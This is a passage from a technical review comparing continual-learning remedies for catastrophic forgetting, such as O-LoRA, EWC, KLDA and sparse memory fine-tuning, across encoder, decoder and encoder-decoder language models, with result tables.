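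The single prompt did not transfer nearly as well. On BERT it beat replay by ten points, but on T5 it did barely better than full fine-tuning. Most of the tasks have only two to five possible answers, so T5 scored far below what guessing would achieve. It was probably answering old tasks with the label words of newer ones, which BERT's separate classifiers make impossible. Training only a few parameters therefore isn't enough to protect a generative model if every task changes the same ones.

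Razdaibiedina and colleagues didn't test a decoder-only model, which may need the prompts in a different order. T5's encoder lets all the prompts attend to one another, and the prompt for Amazon reviews attended strongly to the one for Yelp reviews. In a decoder, a new prompt at the start of the input can't attend to the older prompts that follow it. Placing the new prompt after the older ones would let it attend to them.

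### Low-rank modules

With LoRA, a layer with frozen weights *W* computes *Wx + ABx*, where *A* and *B* are the small trainable matrices. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, adapted LoRA for sequences of tasks. Their method, O-LoRA, adds a new pair of matrices for each task, freezes the old pairs, and penalises overlap between the new *A* and each old one:

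$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{i<t} \lVert A_i^{\top} A_t \rVert^2$$

The penalty is zero when the columns of the new matrix are perpendicular to the columns of every old matrix. Each task then changes the layer's output in directions that earlier tasks didn't use. After training, all the pairs can be added into *W*, which removes the need to select one at test time.

O-LoRA doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its performance on old tasks. Text from an old task still passes through the new matrices, which add *A*ₜ*B*ₜ*x* to the layer's output. This addition avoids the directions that the old task's module used, but it can still disturb pretrained features that the task relies on.

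Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on T5 and LLaMA-7B, using four classification datasets in three orders. The prompts described each task and listed its possible answers, which made it easier to tell the tasks apart.

| Model | O-LoRA | Joint training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 74.7 | 78.5 | 3.8 |
| T5-large | 75.8 | 80.0 | 4.2 |
| T5-XL | 78.6 | 79.9 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 1.0 |

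T5-XL scored higher than the larger LLaMA, which led Wang and colleagues to suggest that encoder-decoders may resist forgetting better. But LLaMA came slightly closer to the score it reached with joint training, which doesn't support their suggestion.

The method's parts affected the two models differently. This table gives results for one task order. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. LLaMA scored 37.5% on it before the task sequence, and guessing gives 25%.

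| Method | T5-large, trained tasks | LLaMA-7B, trained tasks | LLaMA-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA module, retrained on every task | 44.6 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| New module for each task, no penalty | 66.0 | 33.1 | 28.6 |
| O-LoRA | 75.4 | 76.8 | 33.6 |

Adding separate modules without the penalty raised T5's score by 21 points but lowered LLaMA's by 14. O-LoRA performed best on both models, so the complete method transferred even though one of its parts did not. The LLaMA model had already been instruction-tuned on the Alpaca data, which may have contributed to the difference.

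O-LoRA's comparison with LFPT5 looks unreliable. LFPT5 trains a prompt on T5 that both solves the tasks and generates replay examples. Its scores are exactly 20 points higher in the O-LoRA paper than in the Progressive Prompts paper for all three task orders, so one set probably contains a copying error. The lower scores fit better with Wang and colleagues' statement that O-LoRA improved on LFPT5 by more than 24%, because the two methods differ by only three points in Wang and colleagues' table.

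### What LoRA gives up

Models trained with ordinary LoRA often forget less than fully fine-tuned ones, but they may also learn less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this trade-off on encoders, where LoRA reduced forgetting but full fine-tuning had the higher final average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%).

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit from LoRA on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. After the model was taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, its F1 score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA.

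In some of their extra runs, LoRA and full fine-tuning learned the new facts about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.56. Scores on Natural Questions fell from about 0.14 to 0.09 with LoRA and to 0.05 with full fine-tuning. But LoRA was slightly worse on maths problems, with a loss of 2.2 compared with 2.0. In TRACE, it also forgot the trained tasks far more than full fine-tuning did.

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) may explain such mixed results. In a mathematical model of a two-layer network learning two tasks, low rank alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Forgetting also depends on the direction of the update relative to the first task's features, and once those features have specialised, LoRA forgets as much as full fine-tuning. This supports the idea behind O-LoRA, though the model is much simpler than a transformer.

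Developers can also add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a stronger penalty reduced forgetting but made the model learn more slowly or learn less.

### Weight penalties

EWC seems to help generative models slightly more than classifiers. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-2's average score on three tasks from 39.3% to 47.0%. Momeni and colleagues used LoRA to train Mistral-7B, a decoder, to write class names. EWC raised its scores on their four datasets by one to four points, which is a small improvement when joint training scores above 90%. EWC hardly helped Weyssow and colleagues' code models, although two related penalties did reduce forgetting.

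On T5, whether replay beats EWC depends on the amount of data, and replay isn't reliably better when there are only a few examples. When Razdaibiedina and colleagues trained with 16 examples per task, replay scored 38.0% and EWC 40.6%. In the O-LoRA paper, on the same four datasets, replay scored 57.8% and EWC 50.3%. Hazard and colleagues report that replay led EWC by 29 points.

### Frozen features with a statistical classifier

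If a frozen model already separates the classes, a method can learn new ones by collecting statistics, without any gradient training. The method KLDA, from Momeni and colleagues, does this with linear discriminant analysis. It computes the average feature vector μₘ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary within classes. A text with features *x* then gets the score

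$$s_m(x) = x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_m - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_m$$

for class *m*, and the highest score wins. Learning a new class doesn't change the averages of old classes. It does update Σ, but the final matrix is the same whatever order the classes arrive in. Before computing these statistics, KLDA expands each feature vector into 5,000 random cosine functions of it, which lets the classifier draw curved boundaries between classes.

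Most of the improvement comes from the covariance matrix. With BART's features, assigning each text to the nearest class average gave 75.9% over four datasets. Adding the covariance matrix raised this to 90.7%, and adding the cosine functions raised it to 92.4%, about the same as joint training (92.5%). Zheng and colleagues had found that class averages make poor probes because all the feature vectors point in similar directions. The inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, so smaller but more consistent differences between classes count for more.

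Momeni and colleagues then tried other models. The table compares the average of five KLDA classifiers with joint fine-tuning, in percent.

| Model | Type | CLINC150: KLDA | CLINC150: joint | Banking77: KLDA | Banking77: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder-only | 95.0 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder-only | 96.3 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| BART-base | encoder-decoder | 96.6 | 95.3 | 93.0 | 91.4 |
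| T5-3b | encoder-decoder | 96.0 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B | decoder-only | 97.1 | 97.6 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

In every row, KLDA either beat joint training or came within a point of it. This is the clearest case of a remedy working on all three model types, and it requires neither replay nor the task identity. Unlike SEQ*, which fine-tunes the backbone on the first task, KLDA does not fine-tune it at all. On CLINC150 with BART, KLDA trained in about ten seconds, compared with four minutes for joint fine-tuning.

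However, the datasets suit the method because they consist mostly of short user requests, which pretrained models already separate well. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer in fields where the frozen features are less suitable. They also chose one setting of the cosine functions separately for each model.

### Choosing from a short list in the prompt

A decoder can also learn classes from descriptions in its prompt, without any change to its weights, but the prompt grows with every class. Momeni and colleagues address this with InCA, which first narrows down the classes. The language model writes topic tags for the text, and a small encoder turns the tags into vectors. A statistical classifier similar to KLDA then selects up to three likely classes. The language model receives summaries of only those classes and chooses one.

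With Mistral-7B, InCA scored 94.4% on CLINC150 and 84.9% on Banking77 when the prompt contained only a short list of classes. When the prompt contained summaries of all the classes, the scores fell to 86.9% and 65.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which accepts much longer prompts, also did better with the short list, but by less than three points on each dataset.

KLDA with the same Mistral model was more accurate than InCA on all four datasets, by 3 to 12 points. But InCA works with models whose weights are private and needs few training examples. With ten per class, it beat joint fine-tuning.

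Both methods require a closed list of labels. A bank can list 77 kinds of customer request and collect statistics for each, but there is no such list of possible summaries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and almost none appear in any training set. Treating each token as a class wouldn't solve this, because the right next token depends on the task and on what the model has already written. A single average for the word "the" would blend all the contexts in which it occurs. These classifiers could still help a generative model by recognising which task a request belongs to, and so which prompt or module to use.

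### Attaching a key-value bottleneck to a decoder

The discrete key-value bottleneck, which Diera and colleagues adapted from the vision paper *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2022), currently has the same restriction because it averages the values it retrieves over the whole text to make one prediction. Attaching it to a decoder that generates text would require several changes.

The averaging would have to be removed for a decoder, which makes a prediction at every position and needs separate retrieved values for each one. Averaging over the whole text during training would also give the model information about the tokens it is supposed to predict.

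The values would also need a new role. In the version without a trainable output layer, each value holds one number per class. With 64 codebooks of 4,096 values each and a vocabulary of 50,000, this version would have about 13 billion trainable numbers, around a hundred times the size of the smallest GPT-2. A more practical design would keep the pretrained vocabulary head and use the values to rebuild the features it takes as input. For a model with 768 features, each value would hold only 12 numbers, for a total of about 3 million.

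Values that start out random would destroy the decoder's ability to generate text. Developers would have to train them on general text first, or start them at zero and add them to the original features. The second option would also limit the harm from replacing each feature vector with its nearest key, which discards details that may matter for choosing the next word.

Common words like "the" and "is" pose a further problem because they appear in texts from every task, so training on a new task would change values that the old tasks also use. An error on one such word hardly affects a label based on an average over the whole text, but it can spoil a generated sentence.

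### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues addressed the problem of shared values in a related design. They pretrained a language model with a memory of one million key-value slots in place of the feed-forward network in layer 12 of 22. For each token, the memory layer performs four lookups, retrieves 32 slots in each, and combines their values in a weighted sum. Unlike the bottleneck, the memory sits inside the model, so the other layers and the vocabulary head work as usual.

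Simply fine-tuning every slot that a text retrieves still caused forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore update only the slots that the new text uses unusually often. In each training batch, slot *i* gets the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where *c*(*i*) is the number of times the batch retrieves the slot, *B* is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and *n*ᵢ is the number of those that also use the slot. If two slots are equally active in the new batch, but general text uses one in 10 batches and the other in 900, the first scores about 43 times higher. The method updates the values of the top-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

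With 500 slots updated per batch, the model learned the 1,000 trivia facts at least as well as it did with the other methods. Its score on Natural Questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. In a second experiment, the model learned from Wikipedia passages with 10,000 slots updated per batch, and it again forgot much less than with the other methods when it had learned the same amount.

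The methods used different optimisers, which complicates the comparison. Sparse memory fine-tuning used plain gradient descent, while the other two used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW. When the other two used plain gradient descent, they forgot less than with AdamW but also learned less.

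Their model had its memory from the start of pretraining. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added a memory to an already trained decoder, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing the feed-forward networks in three layers. The model immediately got worse and needed a recovery stage on general instructions, and one would expect the same after adding a bottleneck. It then learned trivia with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning made it worse at maths. However, the model also learned little from full fine-tuning in the same number of steps, so the settings for full fine-tuning may have been poor. A new rule for choosing which memory slots to update reduced forgetting on one dataset and slightly increased it on another.

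Both sparse-memory studies taught the models facts, and neither tested a sequence of different skills. The bottleneck did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when BERT had to share what it learned between product types, and sparse memory might have the same weakness on tasks that build on one another.

### The remedies compared

Scores in the table are final accuracies in percent unless it states otherwise. Blank cells mark combinations that none of these studies tested.

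| Remedy | Encoder-only | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored replay | BERT: 57.8, up from 18.4 | GPT-2 with a classifier: 74.5, up from 9.8 | T5: 38.0 to 76.9, up from 28.5 | Strong for trained tasks; weaker for general abilities |
| Generated replay | | GPT-2: near joint training on five tasks, 43 to 58 with many classes | LAMOL did not protect T0 | Moderate; results vary greatly |
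| EWC | Usually no gain | From no gain to 8 points | T5: 47.9, up from 28.5 | Moderate; depends on output and data |
| Progressive Prompts | BERT: 69.3 (joint 69.9) | | T5: 79.5 (joint 76.3) | Strong for BERT and T5, if the task is known |
| Ordinary LoRA | Less forgetting, but 59.5 against 64.5 for full fine-tuning | General facts: 71% loss against 89%; worse than full fine-tuning in TRACE | T5: 43.7 on four tasks, 1.6 on fifteen | Moderate; results conflict |
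| O-LoRA | | LLaMA-7B: 76.1 (joint 77.1) | T5-XL: 78.6 (joint 79.9) | Moderate; only classification compared with joint training |
| KLDA | BERT: 95.0 (joint 94.6) | Mistral: 97.1 (joint 97.6) | T5: 96.0 (joint 96.9) | Strong, but only for closed lists of labels |
| InCA | | Mistral: 94.4 (joint 97.6) | | Moderate; one study, closed lists only |
| Discrete key-value bottleneck | BERT on R8: 81 to 82, up from 3.4 | | | Weak; one study with small test sets |
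| Sparse memory fine-tuning | | General facts: 11% loss against 89% | | Moderate for learning facts; untested on other skills |
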